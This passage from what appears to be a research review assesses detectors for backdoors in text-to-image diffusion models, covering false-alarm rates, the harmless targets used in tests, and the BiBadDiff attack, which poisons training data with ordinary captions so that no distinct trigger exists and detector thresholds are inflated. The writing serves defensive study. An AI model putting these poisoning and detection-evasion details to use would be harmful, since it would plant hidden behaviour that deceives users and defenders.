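The DAA, SET and NDDL papers do not report the share of triggered prompts caught at a fixed low false-alarm rate, and their tests are too small to measure such a rate. If a detector flags none of n benign prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). The SET comparison has about 500 benign prompts per attack and the NDDL comparison has 1,000, so a detector with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6% in the first and 0.3% in the second. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

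GrainPS has the best result against a text trigger that can be calculated from published results. On the Rickrolling attack, it caught 94.5% of triggered prompts and flagged slightly under 1% of clean ones, which would still mean more than 8,000 false alarms per million clean prompts. TERD's check of the starting noise comes closer to the low false-alarm rate a service needs. It made no errors on 50,000 samples, and if half of those were clean, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.012%.

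A service could send flagged prompts to a second detector. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, false alarms would fall from 49,995 to about 2,500, and the two together would still catch about 90 of the 100 triggered prompts. Even then, only about one in 29 prompts flagged by both would be an attack, and detectors that read the same attention maps are unlikely to err independently.

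### Harmless targets in the tests

Experiments on these attacks mostly use harmless targets, although papers often cite the risk of violent or sexual images to justify the research. In the DAA benchmark, the targets Wang and colleagues describe in words include a white teapot, a green mountain bike, a flamingo and a whale leaping out of the water. The closest to violence is a man hunting with a rifle in a forest. BackdoorDM uses cats and black-and-white photographs.

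Detectors that read the model's internals may work about as well on explicit targets as on harmless ones. The attacks they miss are mainly those that leave the rest of the picture unchanged or hide their traces, and an attacker can do either with an explicit target. But the results could differ if the model had seldom seen such content in training, because the attacker would then have to teach it something new and might alter it more. A filter that examines finished images might also catch explicit targets without any sign of a trigger, though it would miss a harmless target such as a zebra. Without tests on explicit targets, nobody knows how large either effect is.

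### Poisoning without a distinct trigger

Every benign-only detector assumes that ordinary prompts show how the model behaves when its backdoor is inactive. BiBadDiff, one of the attacks in BackdoorDM, breaks this assumption. The attacker mislabels part of the training data with ordinary captions of the form "A photo of a [class name]" and leaves the training procedure unchanged. Any user might write the caption that triggers the attacker's content, so a detector has no odd character or unusual phrase to find.

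As an invented example, suppose the class is "church" and 5% of the defender's reference prompts mention churches. The defender uses NaviT2I's rule for the threshold, the mean plus 1.2 standard deviations. If normal prompts have a mean score of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold without the church prompts is 1.64. If the church prompts all score 4.0, including them raises the mean to 1.53, the standard deviation to 0.60 and the threshold to 2.25. A prompt with a score of 2.0, perhaps from a different backdoor in the same model, would now pass.

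Some calculations are less affected by this than others. NDDL rescales each of its measurements by the median and the typical distance from the median, which a few unusual prompts barely change. But its threshold still depends on a mean and a standard deviation, and its prediction network may learn the poisoned behaviour as part of normal generation.

More careful statistics cannot solve the problem if the poisoning affects many prompts, or if the defender has labelled all the church prompts as benign. The DAA benchmark makes its benign prompts by removing the trigger, but in this case there is no separate trigger to remove.

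BiBadDiff did not work well in BackdoorDM. The attacker's patch appeared in 34.1% of the images, and the model drew only 19.5% of the details in ordinary prompts correctly, so a user would soon notice the problem. Lin and colleagues suggest that the attack suits simple captions better than the detailed ones they used. A more selective version could be harder to notice. The defender would then need to compare the suspect model's images with those of a trusted model given the same prompts, but there may be no trusted model to use if the suspect model has had extensive fine-tuning of its own.
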